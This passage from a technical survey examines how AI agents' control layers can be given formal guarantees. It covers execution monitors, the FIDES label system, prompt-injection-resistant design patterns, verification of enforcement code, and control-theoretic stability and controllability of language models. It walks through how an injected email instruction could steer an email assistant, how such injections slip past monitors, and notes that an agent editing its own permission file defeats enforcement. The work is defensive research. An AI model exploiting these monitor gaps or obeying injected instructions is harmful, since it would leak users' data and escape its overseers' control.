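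Schneider showed that a monitor limited to halting a program can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some specified bad thing never happens. These rules meet three conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, not on other possible runs. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step may excuse it, because the program might stop before that step. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to act.

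One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to remember only whether a read has happened. It permits every action before a read, and after one it halts the program at the first attempt to send. A control layer could enforce the same rule on an agent's tool calls, regardless of what the file contains.

No monitor can enforce the rule that everyone who pays eventually receives the service, because the service may still come after any delay. A monitor can enforce the weaker rule that a seller who has taken payment does nothing else before delivering, but a seller who takes the money and then does nothing also complies with that rule. Monitors cannot enforce some safety properties either. For example, a rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource is violated at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot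 prevent the violation by halting the program, because time keeps passing.

Rules against leaks are even harder to enforce. Whether an email gives away a secret depends on whether the agent would have sent the same email if the secret had been different, and a single run cannot show that. As Schneider notes, monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule. That rule may also block runs that leak nothing.

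Amer and colleagues also ask whether any algorithm can carry out the monitor's check. In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden finite sequences of actions. The empty sequence is never forbidden, and every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. As with guards, a sound monitor stops every run that is about to become forbidden, a permissive one never stops a permitted run, and an exact one is both sound and permissive. They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which sequences are forbidden.

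The proof resembles the one for guards. If an algorithm can decide whether the policy permits a sequence, a programmer can use it as the monitor. In the other direction, an exact monitor can be used to test a sequence by applying it to each of the sequence's initial parts in turn. It lets the whole sequence through exactly when the policy permits it, so it decides the policy. If the policy is undecidable, every monitor that blocks all forbidden sequences also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and every monitor that allows all permitted sequences also allows infinitely many forbidden ones.

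Although the two theorems have the same form, monitors do much better than guards, because rules about actions are often decidable where the matching rules about text are not. In the earlier example, a program runs some other program *P* and deletes the user's files only if *P* stops. No guard can determine from the text of every such program whether the deletion will ever happen. A monitor doesn't need to determine this, because it can let the program run and refuse the deletion if the program requests it. Amer and colleagues show that this works without error for any list of named actions, as long as the monitor observes every action and can stop it.

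The advantage disappears when the harm is in the content an action delivers. If the policy forbids delivering any text from an undecidable set, the monitor has to classify each text when it is delivered, and no monitor can do this correctly for every text. An agent that writes a harmful program to disk performs only the ordinary action of writing a file. A second monitor may still catch the harm later if it observes whatever runs the program.

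A control layer rarely needs to halt the whole agent. It can refuse one call, tell the model so and let it try something else. Schneider found that adding this option does not change which rules a monitor can enforce. Amer and colleagues note from later work that monitors can enforce more rules if they may also suppress actions or insert new ones. Designers can also run several monitors together to enforce all their rules, instead of writing one large policy.

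### Labels that record where data came from

A list of forbidden actions is too crude for the email assistant, which should send some emails but not others. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed a system called FIDES that makes the decision whether to allow an action depend on where the data behind the request came from. FIDES is a planner, the part of the control layer that decides after each message whether to query the model, call a tool or finish.

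Every piece of data in FIDES carries two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the system combines data, it combines the labels by fixed rules:

- The result is trusted only if every ingredient is trusted.
- The people who may read the result are those who may read every ingredient. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both.

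Combining data therefore never restores trust or adds a reader. The labels form a *join-semilattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

Tools label the data they return, and can label each field separately. For example, an email's timestamp might be trusted while its body is not. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start out as trusted and public.

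Nobody can trace precisely which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything the model read. This is safe but often too strict. Costa and colleagues mention newer methods that try to identify the messages that influenced a response and regenerate it from those alone, but FIDES does not rely on them.

Just before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first permits a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The second permits the agent to send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

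With the readers policy alone, an attacker could still make the agent send email, but only to people who are allowed to read the contents anyway. The agent could send confidential data to someone outside the list of readers if only the trust policy applied, but only when trusted text led it to, so a designer can presume that the user meant it. Applying both policies gives the strongest protection but blocks the most legitimate work.

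### Keeping untrusted text away from the main model

Labels alone would make the email assistant nearly useless. Once the model reads an email from an outsider, its whole conversation becomes untrusted. The trust policy then blocks every outgoing email, whether an attacker or the user asked for it.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data in variables, which are named storage slots in the planner's memory. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation has so far, the planner stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without reading the contents. Less restricted data stays visible, so the model can still use it.

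FIDES uses a second, isolated model, which has no tools, to read and summarise emails. Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern.

Suppose the mailbox contains three emails about the project. The first circulated among the user, the manager and a designer, and the second among the user, the manager and an accountant. The outsider sent the third only to the user, and it contains the request for the top email in the mailbox.

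1. The user's request enters the conversation as trusted text. The main model requests a search of the mailbox, and the check permits it.
2. The search tool returns the emails with their labels. The bodies are untrusted, so the planner puts them in variables and the main model receives only the names.
3. The main model asks the isolated model to summarise the contents of those variables. The isolated model reads the outsider's sentence along with everything else. It may even obey the sentence, but it has no tools, so all it can produce is text.
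4. The planner stores this text in a new variable and labels it untrusted.
5. The main model requests an email to the manager, with the new variable as the body. It has read nothing untrusted, so its choices of tool and recipient count as trusted. The planner replaces the variable's name with the summary, and the policy check runs before the email goes out.

The strictest trust policy refuses the email because the body is untrusted. FIDES can also apply a finer-grained policy, which allows the email because it requires trust for the choice of tool and the recipient but not for the body.

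The readers policy would refuse to send the manager a summary of all three emails if the permitted readers of an email are its sender and recipients, as Costa and colleagues assume in their tests. The user and the manager may both read a summary of the first two emails, but only the user may read one that includes the third, because the manager never received it. The outsider could thus block the user's task just by writing to the mailbox. To prevent this, a designer would have to leave out the readers policy where the recipient comes from the user's own request, or exclude emails from strangers from the search.

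The main model can also open a variable itself, with a tool called *inspect*, instead of using the isolated model. This makes its conversation untrusted, so the check blocks any later request to send, whether the user or an attacker prompted it. Security therefore does not depend on the main model using the variables sensibly, but the user may not get the summary if it doesn't. On the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used, no real attack succeeded against FIDES with its checks turned on, but it completed fewer tasks than with them off.

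### When the plan depends on the data

Summarizing emails takes the same sequence of tool calls whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such tasks *data independent*. Other tasks, such as creating a calendar entry if any of the latest three emails contains a meeting request, are *data dependent*. The main model needs some information about the emails to plan these tasks.

FIDES exposes as little information as possible to the main model. The main model queries the isolated model about whether there is a meeting request and requires a true-or-false answer. Software enforces this format by restricting which tokens the isolated model can produce, a technique called constrained decoding. The main model reads the answer and, if it is true, has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants into another variable. The main model then passes that variable to the calendar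 tool without reading it.

The true-or-false answer is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit of information, which is too little to hold a sentence of instructions. FIDES adds the type of each value to its label, with true-or-false answers at the bottom, choices from a fixed list above them and free text at the top. A policy can then accept an untrusted true-or-false answer where it would refuse untrusted free text.

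An attacker can still change a no to a yes and put false details in the calendar entry. Costa and colleagues argue only that a true-or-false value is unlikely to lead to an injection by itself, which is a reasonable judgement but not a proof. Repeated queries from the main model also let more information through. Twenty yes-or-no answers have more than a million possible combinations, so a designer who relies on this exception should probably also limit the number of queries.

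### Explicit secrecy and what it leaves out

Costa and colleagues formally guarantee *explicit secrecy*, a property from earlier research on tracking data through programs. It requires that any sequence of steps the agent might perform have the same effect on the public parts of any two states of the outside world that differ only in their secrets. A call that copies a confidential file to a public web page violates this property, because a different file would produce a different page.

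Costa and colleagues state that their planning loop with labels can enforce this property. Each label is meant to cover everything that went into a value, and a check compares the label with the destination before the value leaves. Their appendix on explicit secrecy gives the definitions and one supporting lemma, but it does not write out a proof that the loop has the property. The definition also treats the model as deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. The claim is plausible, but it has less formal support than the monitor theorems.

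Explicit secrecy covers direct copying of data but not information that an observer can infer from which action the agent chose. Suppose an assistant searches confidential emails for a signed contract and refreshes a public status page only if it finds one. The refresh contains no secret text, but anyone watching the page learns that the contract exists. Side channels, which are unintended signals such as response time or network packet size, are also outside the model.

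The property also does not cover whether the summary is true. The outsider's text could still make the isolated model write an empty or false summary, which the agent would then send to the right person. A designer could require the body to be trusted as well, but then the assistant could not summarise email from outsiders.

A stronger property called *non-interference* would cover the agent's choice of actions. It requires that nothing an observer can see, including whether an action happens, depends on a secret. Costa and colleagues explain that to guarantee this, the control layer would essentially have to forbid any tool call that might have a public effect after any call that might read a secret. An assistant that had looked at a confidential calendar could not then book a taxi or reserve a table. Most useful office work consists of reading private material and then doing something other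 people can see, so few people would want an agent under this rule. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property for this reason, as the designers of web browsers and of a tracking system for Android phones had before them.

### Six ways to design an agent

The main ideas in FIDES belong to a wider family of designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

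| Pattern | How the agent works | What it blocks | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Instructions hidden in tool results | A wrong or malicious choice from the list, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | New actions | False content inside the planned actions, and hostile text in the request |
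| Map-reduce | A separate isolated model processes each document and returns a restricted answer, which other code or another model combines | Influence of one document on the handling of the others | A wrong answer about the hostile document itself |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles variables, and an isolated model reads their contents | Untrusted text reaching the model with tools | False values inside the variables |
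| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models, and the program then runs on the data | Changes to the program after it has read the data | False content that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence of the request on the wording of the reply | Influence of the request on the earlier steps |

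The action selector offers the most protection and the least flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot that can fetch a link to a customer's last order or direct them to the right settings page. It works like a menu that accepts requests in ordinary language. At the other end, code-then-execute can handle quite complicated tasks, because a program can contain conditions and loops, which a fixed list of calls cannot.

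In the map-reduce example, an agent looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate isolated model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. Text in a hostile file can make the model count it as an invoice, but the file's author could have achieved the same by submitting a fake invoice. A wrong answer could matter more in other applications, for example when text in a CV gets its author shortlisted.

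The dual LLM pattern hides untrusted data from the main model, but an attacker can still influence the data that tools receive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an isolated model that finds an email address in untrusted text and stores it in a variable, which the main model passes to the email tool as the recipient. The main model never reads the address, but whoever wrote the text may have chosen it. FIDES blocks such an email when its policy requires a trusted recipient, because the address keeps its untrusted label inside the variable.

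Context minimisation, unlike the other five, deals with a hostile request. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to extract a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query for current offers, then deletes the request before the model writes its answer. The customer's text can still affect the query.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say these patterns give "provable resistance", but they present the patterns as recipes, with informal arguments for what each one blocks. A proof would have to be about a particular program that follows the recipe. The patterns also work by making agents less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it unlikely that agents meant for arbitrary tasks can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. Designers can combine patterns, and the paper covers plan-then-execute,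 dual LLM and code-then-execute for an email and calendar assistant.

### Languages for writing permissions

Several researchers have designed languages for writing the rules that a monitor applies. Schneider's notation from 2000 pairs each condition on the next step with an update to the monitor's memory. In this notation, the rule against sending after reading a file takes one variable and three short lines. Progent, which Tianneng Shi and colleagues published in 2025, is a language for agents in which a rule allows or forbids a tool call according to the tool's name and the values of its arguments. For example, a rule could allow the email tool to run only if the recipient is the manager. Such rules are easy to check, but they ignore where a value came from, so they cannot express "any address that the user supplied, but none that came from a stranger's email", which requires labels. Costa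 and colleagues point out that their loop could also keep the history of labelled actions and apply rules to whole sequences, which would cover the rules in Balunović and colleagues' *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* from 2024. With any of these languages, the guarantee is only that the agent obeys the rules as written. This limitation matters most when a language model drafts the rules from the user's request, as it can in Progent.

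### What the guarantees take for granted

All these designs assume that the labels, or whatever else separates trusted from untrusted data, are correct. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its addresses, and acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. Trust is harder to infer. A company might treat mail from its own staff as trusted, but an attacker who takes over an employee's account could then send mail that is treated as trusted. Costa and colleagues also mention upgrading a document to trusted after a prompt injection detector has passed it. This would let the agent do more, but the deterministic guarantee would depend on the detector's error rate.

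FIDES also trusts the descriptions of its tools. The main model reads these descriptions as part of its instructions, so a dishonest supplier could put an injection in a tool's description. The labels also depend on an accurate account of which data each tool reads and changes. Outsiders may be able to observe even a web search, since it can show up in a website's visitor statistics. Schneider made a similar point about the rule against sending after reading, which works only if the definition of "send" includes every way to get a message out. Some of these ways may be deep in the system.

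The user's request is also assumed to be trustworthy. That assumption fails when the user is hostile or pastes in a stranger's text, and context minimisation only partly helps.

The policy must also match what people want, because a monitor can perfectly enforce a badly chosen rule. Amer and colleagues stress that compliance with a policy does not establish safety, and that a restriction can itself do harm by withholding something people need. For the email assistant, a rule that only the manager may receive email would keep the summary from a deputy who needs it while the manager is on leave.

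Finally, the enforcement code must work, and the agent must be unable to interfere with it. Schneider requires that every relevant step reach the monitor and that the monitored program be unable to alter the monitor's memory. A coding agent that can edit its own permission file does not meet this requirement, however good the file's rules are.

### Proving that the enforcement code works

Engineers can reduce the risk of bugs in enforcement code through formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about a program. Until recently this took experts years and was too expensive for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project also found bugs that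 had gone unnoticed for years. According to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), the proofs total a billion lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points that testers use to feed a library large numbers of generated inputs. They concern whether the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, so they don't show that the libraries are free of bugs. They apply to inputs under 64 MB, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment.

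The 64 MB size bound is generous for an email assistant, since ordinary emails contain far less plain text. The choice of property is a more serious limit, because a recipient check that approved every address would never crash and so could pass a proof of this kind without protecting anyone. For enforcement code, a proof would also have to show that every tool call goes through the check and that the check gives the answer the policy requires.

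The processor matters too, because RISC-V is much less common than x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a Linux process running a complete x86 program of a common type from start to finish. Both projects verify the compiled program instead of the source code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct.

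People have also begun to apply AI-assisted verification to software for building agents. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model translate the Claude Agent SDK, one such toolkit, into formal languages. This produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events). Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but caution that it does not establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof shows only that a model of the code meets a particular specification. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the specification and the assumptions. For an agent's control layer, that means stating precisely which actions the user would want to forbid.

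## Proofs from control theory: stability of the combined system

A monitor checks one action at a time, but an agent works in a loop where each result influences the next request. Such a loop can go wrong even if every step is permitted. An assistant might revise a summary ten times and make it slightly worse each time. Engineers dealt with loops like this long before language models existed. According to *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), Norbert Wiener identified feedback in 1948 as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems. Control theory, the branch of mathematics that studies these systems, helped make cruise control and aircraft navigation dependable, and several researchers now want to extend its guarantees to language models.

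### A thermostat in the terms of control theory

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and adjusts the heating to keep it at 20 °C. The thermostat is the *controller*, and the room with its heater is the *plant*, the thing being controlled. The *state* of a system is the information about its present condition that, together with later inputs, determines what happens next. For the room, the temperature is a good enough state. A *disturbance* is an outside influence, such as an open window. The system is a *closed loop* because the thermostat reacts to the temperature it measures. A heater that runs on a timer, whatever the temperature, is under *open-loop* control.

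A desired state is *stable* if a system that starts near it stays near it, and *asymptotically stable* if the system also returns to it over time. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives the formal version, in which the distance from the desired state never exceeds a limit that depends only on the initial distance and shrinks to zero as that distance does.

Proving this directly would require following every possible run of the system. A *Lyapunov function* makes that unnecessary. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step, like the energy of a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. Suppose the gap *x* between the room's temperature and 20 °C halves every hour. Then *V* = *x*² is a Lyapunov function. If the gap starts at 4 degrees, *V* falls from 16 to 4 to 1 in two hours. Finding such a function is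 often the hard part of the proof. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), there are thousands of papers on controllers that adapt while they run, and much of that research has concentrated on constructing Lyapunov functions.

Now suppose someone keeps opening and closing the window, which shifts the temperature by up to 1 degree each hour. The next gap is then at most half the present gap plus 1. However cold the room is at the start, the gap eventually settles to about 2 degrees or less, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2 again. This property, called *input-to-state stability*, means that the effect of the starting point fades and the limit on the remaining gap depends on the largest disturbance. The gap therefore has a limit only if the disturbances do.

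A system is *controllable* if its inputs can bring it to any state. A room with a heater but no cooling unit is not controllable, because the heater cannot bring it to 10 °C on a hot day. A *barrier function* is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. To keep the pipes from freezing, one could use the temperature minus 5. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes safety filters that use such functions. The filter passes the controller's command if the system will stay in the safe region, and otherwise changes the command as little as is needed to keep it there. If someone turns the dial to 2 °C, the filter still holds the room at 5 °C.

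Anyone who claims that an agent is stable should therefore be able to say what its state is, which state is desired, and what limits the disturbance. These three questions are easy to answer for the thermostat.

### Which outputs a prompt can force

The first work to apply control theory to language models studied controllability. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a user can steer a chatbot into any state by choosing prompts. They define the state as the text in the model's context, up to its maximum length, and group equivalent sentences into one "meaning". They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt leads to it almost certainly within a limited number of steps.

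They conclude that chatbots are controllable within the space of meanings, and therefore that an adversary could steer one to any state. The argument depends partly on a postulate that, with high probability, a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings one to one. They give reasons for the postulate but do not prove it for an actual model. Their sufficient condition for controllability is also demanding, because changing a single token, with all others fixed, must be able to produce every possible next token. They leave stability to later work.

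In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) dropped the restriction to meaningful text and ran experiments. Their state is the whole sequence of tokens so far. At each step, either the user or the model adds a token. An output is *reachable* if some added text makes the model produce it, not counting cases where the user types the output directly. They call a model *k*-ε controllable on a set of examples if, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of them, some text of at most *k* tokens makes the model produce the target output.

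The researchers took 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens that, placed before a passage, would make the model continue with the word that actually came next. They succeeded more than 97% of the time with each of three models. When the target was one of the 75 tokens that a model ranked most likely to come next, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they picked targets evenly from the whole ranking, they succeeded only 46% of the time with the one model for which they report this figure. But some of the tokens ranked least likely became the most likely after the researchers added four tokens or fewer. An output's low probability in ordinary use therefore doesn't show that an attacker can't produce it.

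Controllability helps operators and attackers equally, because the definition requires only that a suitable text exists, regardless of who writes it. A thermostat's owner can prevent others from changing the setting, but in the agent loop, the developer's instructions and a stranger's email enter the same sequence of tokens, so both can influence the model's output. Operators and attackers can also use the same methods. For longer prompts, Bhargava and colleagues used a search algorithm that other researchers had invented to produce jailbreaks.

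A defender needs a proof of the opposite kind, that no email an outsider could write will lead to a particular output. Search cannot prove this, because when one search finds no such email, a better one might still find one. Bhargava and colleagues do prove one result about unreachable outputs, for self-attention, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. They divide the output of one self-attention layer into a part due to the fixed text and a part due to the *k* tokens that someone controls. The target is unreachable if the part of the fixed text's contribution that does not point towards it is larger than *k* × γ, because the controlled tokens cannot then make up the difference. Here γ is a number calculated from the layer's weights, the fixed text and a limit on the size of the controlled inputs.

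This is a real guarantee, but it offers the email assistant little protection. It covers only one layer of a model, and the threshold rises in proportion to *k*, so the theorem excludes less as the attacker's text grows, and an email can contain thousands of tokens. The experimental figures do not apply directly either, because they concern one output token from models that were small even in 2023. The added text also came before the passage, like a developer's instructions, whereas an outsider's email usually comes after those instructions.

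Later researchers who studied whole conversations were less optimistic about how far users can steer a model. *GenCtrl* (2026) gives statistical methods for estimating which outputs are reachable in a dialogue, and concludes that current language and image models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks". *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a test in which a user corrected the formality of a small model's text over five turns. When the user gave corrections but no examples, the range of formality the user could reach stopped growing, and most levels were still out of reach after five turns.

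These findings are compatible with the 97% figure, because forcing a single word with algorithmically optimised text is a different task from setting a property of a whole reply with ordinary feedback. The newer results are bad news for operators, but they don't show that defenders are any safer. They establish what a given set of permitted interventions can achieve, and an attacker can use interventions outside that set.

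### A budget for stability

Stability concerns where a system ends up when left to run, whereas reachability describes where it can go. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) studies physical systems, such as vehicles, in which an AI agent can change the controller while it is operating. It defines agency as the authority to make such changes and distinguishes five levels. The last column of the table applies each level to the heating.

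| Level | What the agent may change | Heating example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it follows a fixed rule | Heats in proportion to the gap |
| 2 | Its memory and the controller's settings | Learns how strongly to react in this house |
| 3 | Which tool or controller to use, from a given set | Switches between a winter rule and a summer rule |
| 4 | How the components are connected | Inserts a weather forecast before each decision |
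| 5 | The goal itself | Lowers the target when nobody seems to be at home |

Tool calls belong to level 3, so even a simple language model agent is fairly high on the scale. A fully autonomous system can still be at level 1 if it never changes its own rule.

Control engineers already know how to prove stability when a system only adapts, or only switches, or only suffers delays. Eslami and Yu deal with the combination. Their main theorem guarantees stability if the following inequality holds, together with several technical assumptions:

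γ > *L*<sub>θ</sub>ρ + *L*<sub>d</sub>η + βτ + (ln ν<sub>σ</sub>)/*T*<sub>σ</sub> + (ln ν<sub>c</sub>)/*T*<sub>c</sub>

On the left, γ is the rate at which the Lyapunov function falls while the agent changes nothing. Each term on the right uses up part of it:

- Adaptation costs *L*<sub>θ</sub>ρ, where ρ limits how fast the agent changes the controller's settings and *L*<sub>θ</sub> measures how sensitive the Lyapunov function is to those changes.
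- Redesign costs *L*<sub>d</sub>η, which is the same product for changes to goals and other parts of the design.
- Delay costs βτ, where τ is the longest total delay from sensing, reasoning and waiting for tools, and β measures how much harm a given delay does.
- Switching between controllers costs (ln ν<sub>σ</sub>)/*T*<sub>σ</sub>, where *T*<sub>σ</sub> is the average time between switches and ν<sub>σ</sub> is the largest factor by which the Lyapunov function can jump at a switch.
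- Reconfiguring the components costs (ln ν<sub>c</sub>)/*T*<sub>c</sub>, with the same meanings.

The jumps occur because each controller has its own Lyapunov function. The temperature does not change when the controller switches, but the same temperature may score worse under the new controller's function. The system then needs enough time to recover before the next switch. Two controllers that are each stable can therefore be unstable together if the agent alternates between them too quickly, as it may if it always picks whichever controller looks best at the moment.

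In an invented example, the Lyapunov function decays at a rate of 1.0 per minute and at most doubles at each switch. If nothing else slows the decay, the average time between switches must exceed ln 2 ÷ 1.0, or 0.69 minutes, to guarantee stability. If adaptation reduces the decay rate by 0.2 and delay reduces it by 0.3, the remaining rate is 0.5 and the minimum rises to ln 2 ÷ 0.5, or 1.39 minutes. An agent that switched once a minute would then lose the guarantee, because the function could double at each switch and fall only to 61% of that value before the next, a net rise of 21% per cycle. The real system might still be stable, since the inequality is sufficient for stability but not necessary. If adaptation and delay together reduce the decay rate by 1.0 or more, no time between switches is long enough for the guarantee to hold.

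Eslami and Yu simulated a small system with two controllers. Without adaptation or delay, the theory predicted stability for average times above 1.30 seconds. Their text puts the observed boundary at about 1.2 seconds, which is consistent with a cautious bound. However, the graph's caption gives about 1.35 seconds. If that figure is correct, the system was unstable at some settings where the theory predicted stability, so the estimated constants must have been slightly off. With everything switched on, they also ran one case that was inside the budget by 0.217 and another that exceeded it by 4.662. The first settled and the second diverged, as the inequality predicted, but both cases were too far from the boundary to show much about its precision.

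In these simulations, a simple rule chose the controller based on one variable, and no language model was involved. The constants suggest that it would be hard to use a language model instead. The decay rate was 0.609 and the penalty for delay was 2.5 per second, so a delay of about a quarter of a second would have cancelled the decay. Du and Chan say that language models take seconds to minutes to make supervisory decisions. A slower system, such as a greenhouse, would have different constants and could tolerate much longer delays.

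Ordinary software can enforce some parts of the budget. Many thermostats turn the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C, so the temperature has to move 2 degrees between switches. If it never changes by more than 4 degrees an hour, switches are at least half an hour apart. Eslami and Yu prove a general version of this rule. A control layer could also block another switch until a timer runs out and cap how fast the agent changes any setting, whatever the model outputs.

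The inequality is useful only if the sensitivities are known, and Eslami and Yu concede that bounds on them may be difficult to establish for complex decision processes like those of language models. Their model also includes a signal for messages from people and other agents, with an error term for misunderstanding ambiguous language, but they set this term to zero and leave it for future work. An outsider's email with hidden instructions would enter through this signal, so the theorem does not cover prompt injection. The theorem's dynamics also leave out any other outside disturbance, although the general model of the plant includes one.

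### A stability proof for a fixed catalogue of actions

Prinos, Brush and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Agentic Control*, take a different approach that requires no bound on the model's sensitivity. They consider a company's security team, which must keep adjusting its intrusion-detection software while an attacker adapts. In their design, a language model makes these adjustments using conventional tools that calculate the best response to an attacker, update estimates of what the attacker is doing, and analyse a graph of possible routes through the network. Software restricts the choice of action to a finite catalogue at the point where the tools return their output.

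The proof for this system uses a Lyapunov function, and the proof checker Lean verified every step. It establishes input-to-state stability, with the attacker as the disturbance. It also covers controllability and *observability*, which means the defender can work out the state from incomplete sensor data. Two corollaries extend the result to any controller and any attacker that choose from the catalogues.

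The phrase "any controller" suggests that the guarantee comes from the catalogue and the tools, not from the language model. The heating example shows how that can happen. Suppose the gap still halves every hour, and the controller then adds −1, 0 or +1 degree. By the same arithmetic as for the open window, the gap settles to about 2 degrees or less for every possible sequence of choices. Good choices bring it to zero, the worst choices hold it at 2, and random choices leave it somewhere in between. Because the catalogue limits each adjustment to 1 degree, the controller's mistakes act as a disturbance with a known limit.

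If this reading is right, replacing the model with a weaker one should affect how well the system performs but not whether it is stable. The experiments are consistent with this. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attacker's expected payoff was 59% lower than with a simple fixed rule in all 40 runs. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the results were worse, but the model never left the catalogue in 40 further runs. Prinos and colleagues also conclude that stability does not depend on the controller's ability. They say, too, that the model's randomness makes its search for strategies more creative. That claim is harder to reconcile with the Sonnet results, which did not vary across four settings of the model's randomness. With these tools, the model may have had little to decide, at least in that test.

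So the model contributed to the measured 59%, while the proof comes from the rest of the design. This is a considerable strength when an attacker can get text into the model's input. If an intruder plants instructions in a log file and the model follows them, it can still choose only from the catalogue, and the corollary covers every such choice. The intruder could still cause the worst outcome that the proof allows, which may be much worse than what a weak model produces when it has not been manipulated. Runs with Haiku do not measure that worst case.

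The proof also requires the designer to show that every sequence of catalogue entries is acceptable, not just each entry alone. Eslami and Yu's two controllers, for example, were each stable alone but unstable in rapid alternation. The attacker's techniques also come from a catalogue, so the theorem does not cover a real intruder who uses a technique that is not on the list. Finally, Lean does not guarantee that definitions are correct, as Doll and Shames (2026) point out in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, so the mathematical network may not behave like the company's real one. Prinos and colleagues report that their claims held with a margin on 282 attack graphs from real enterprises, which is useful evidence on that point but does not prove it.

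Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, divide the work in a similar way. They assign each language model agent one quantity to keep at a target value, as engineers do with the control loops of a chemical plant. A fixed priority rule resolves conflicts between agents. For example, if one agent requests a fan setting of 40% to save heat and another requests 60% to remove damp air, a rule that takes the maximum sets the fan to 60%. They tested the design on dairy barn ventilation in a four-day scenario, with small models making decisions every five minutes. They state that the system resolves every conflict deterministically, "regardless of the LLM output". This is easy to accept when ordinary code applies the rules, but the claim would need a separate argument for another version they tried, in which a Claude model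 coordinates the agents.

### Weaker guarantees as the model acts more directly

In both the barn and the security team, something other than the model makes the final decision. Du and Chan reviewed research on language models in vehicles, robots, factories and communication networks, and found that the strength of the guarantee depends mainly on the model's role.

| Role of the model | Example | What researchers can still prove |
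|---|---|---|
| Designer, before the system runs | LLM4PLC writes code for industrial controllers, and other software verifies it before use | Whatever conventional verification can establish about the finished code |
| Supervisor, while the system runs | LanguageMPC adjusts the parameters of a conventional driving controller | Stability of the inner controller, if the model's settings stay within limits |
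| Direct controller | RT-2 outputs a robot's movements | Very little; the evidence comes from tests |

For the middle row, Du and Chan give a general method that treats each setting the model chooses as the ideal setting plus an error. If the inner controller is input-to-state stable, and a small error in the setting causes only a proportionately small change in its behaviour, then the whole system stays within a distance of the desired state that grows with the size of the error. They call this a design template, not a theorem, because its users have to establish the assumptions for each application.

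The weak point is the assumption that the error is bounded. In the abstract of their survey, Du and Chan list hallucinations (confident but unfounded outputs) as bounded disturbances. They later acknowledge that the error "is not yet a bounded disturbance", since a model can be just as confident when it is wrong. They consider finding such a bound the field's most important open theoretical problem, and report that there are almost no Lyapunov-based analyses of systems with a language model in the loop.

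One way to get a bound is conformal prediction, which uses a set of test cases to calibrate how sure a model must be before it acts, and makes it ask for help otherwise. The result is a statistical claim about cases like the tested ones. The software around the model can also impose a bound, which makes the guarantee deterministic. If a language model chooses the target temperature and the software accepts only values from 16 to 23 °C, the target is never more than 4 degrees away from an ideal of 20, whatever anyone has written to the model.

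The guarantee is also modest, because a stability proof takes the target as given and offers no protection against a supervisor that has picked a bad one. A heating system that holds a room at 16 °C is stable even if that is too cold for the people in it. The bottom row of the table lacks even this guarantee. Du and Chan cite demonstrations in which attackers got language models to make robots perform unsafe actions, and they treat an independent safety filter as indispensable.

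### What the state of an email assistant would be

Temperatures and an attacker's expected payoff are numbers, and it is clear which values are better. The email assistant's state consists of a list of messages, a mailbox and a folder of sent mail. Researchers disagree, mostly implicitly, about whether stability means anything for such a system.

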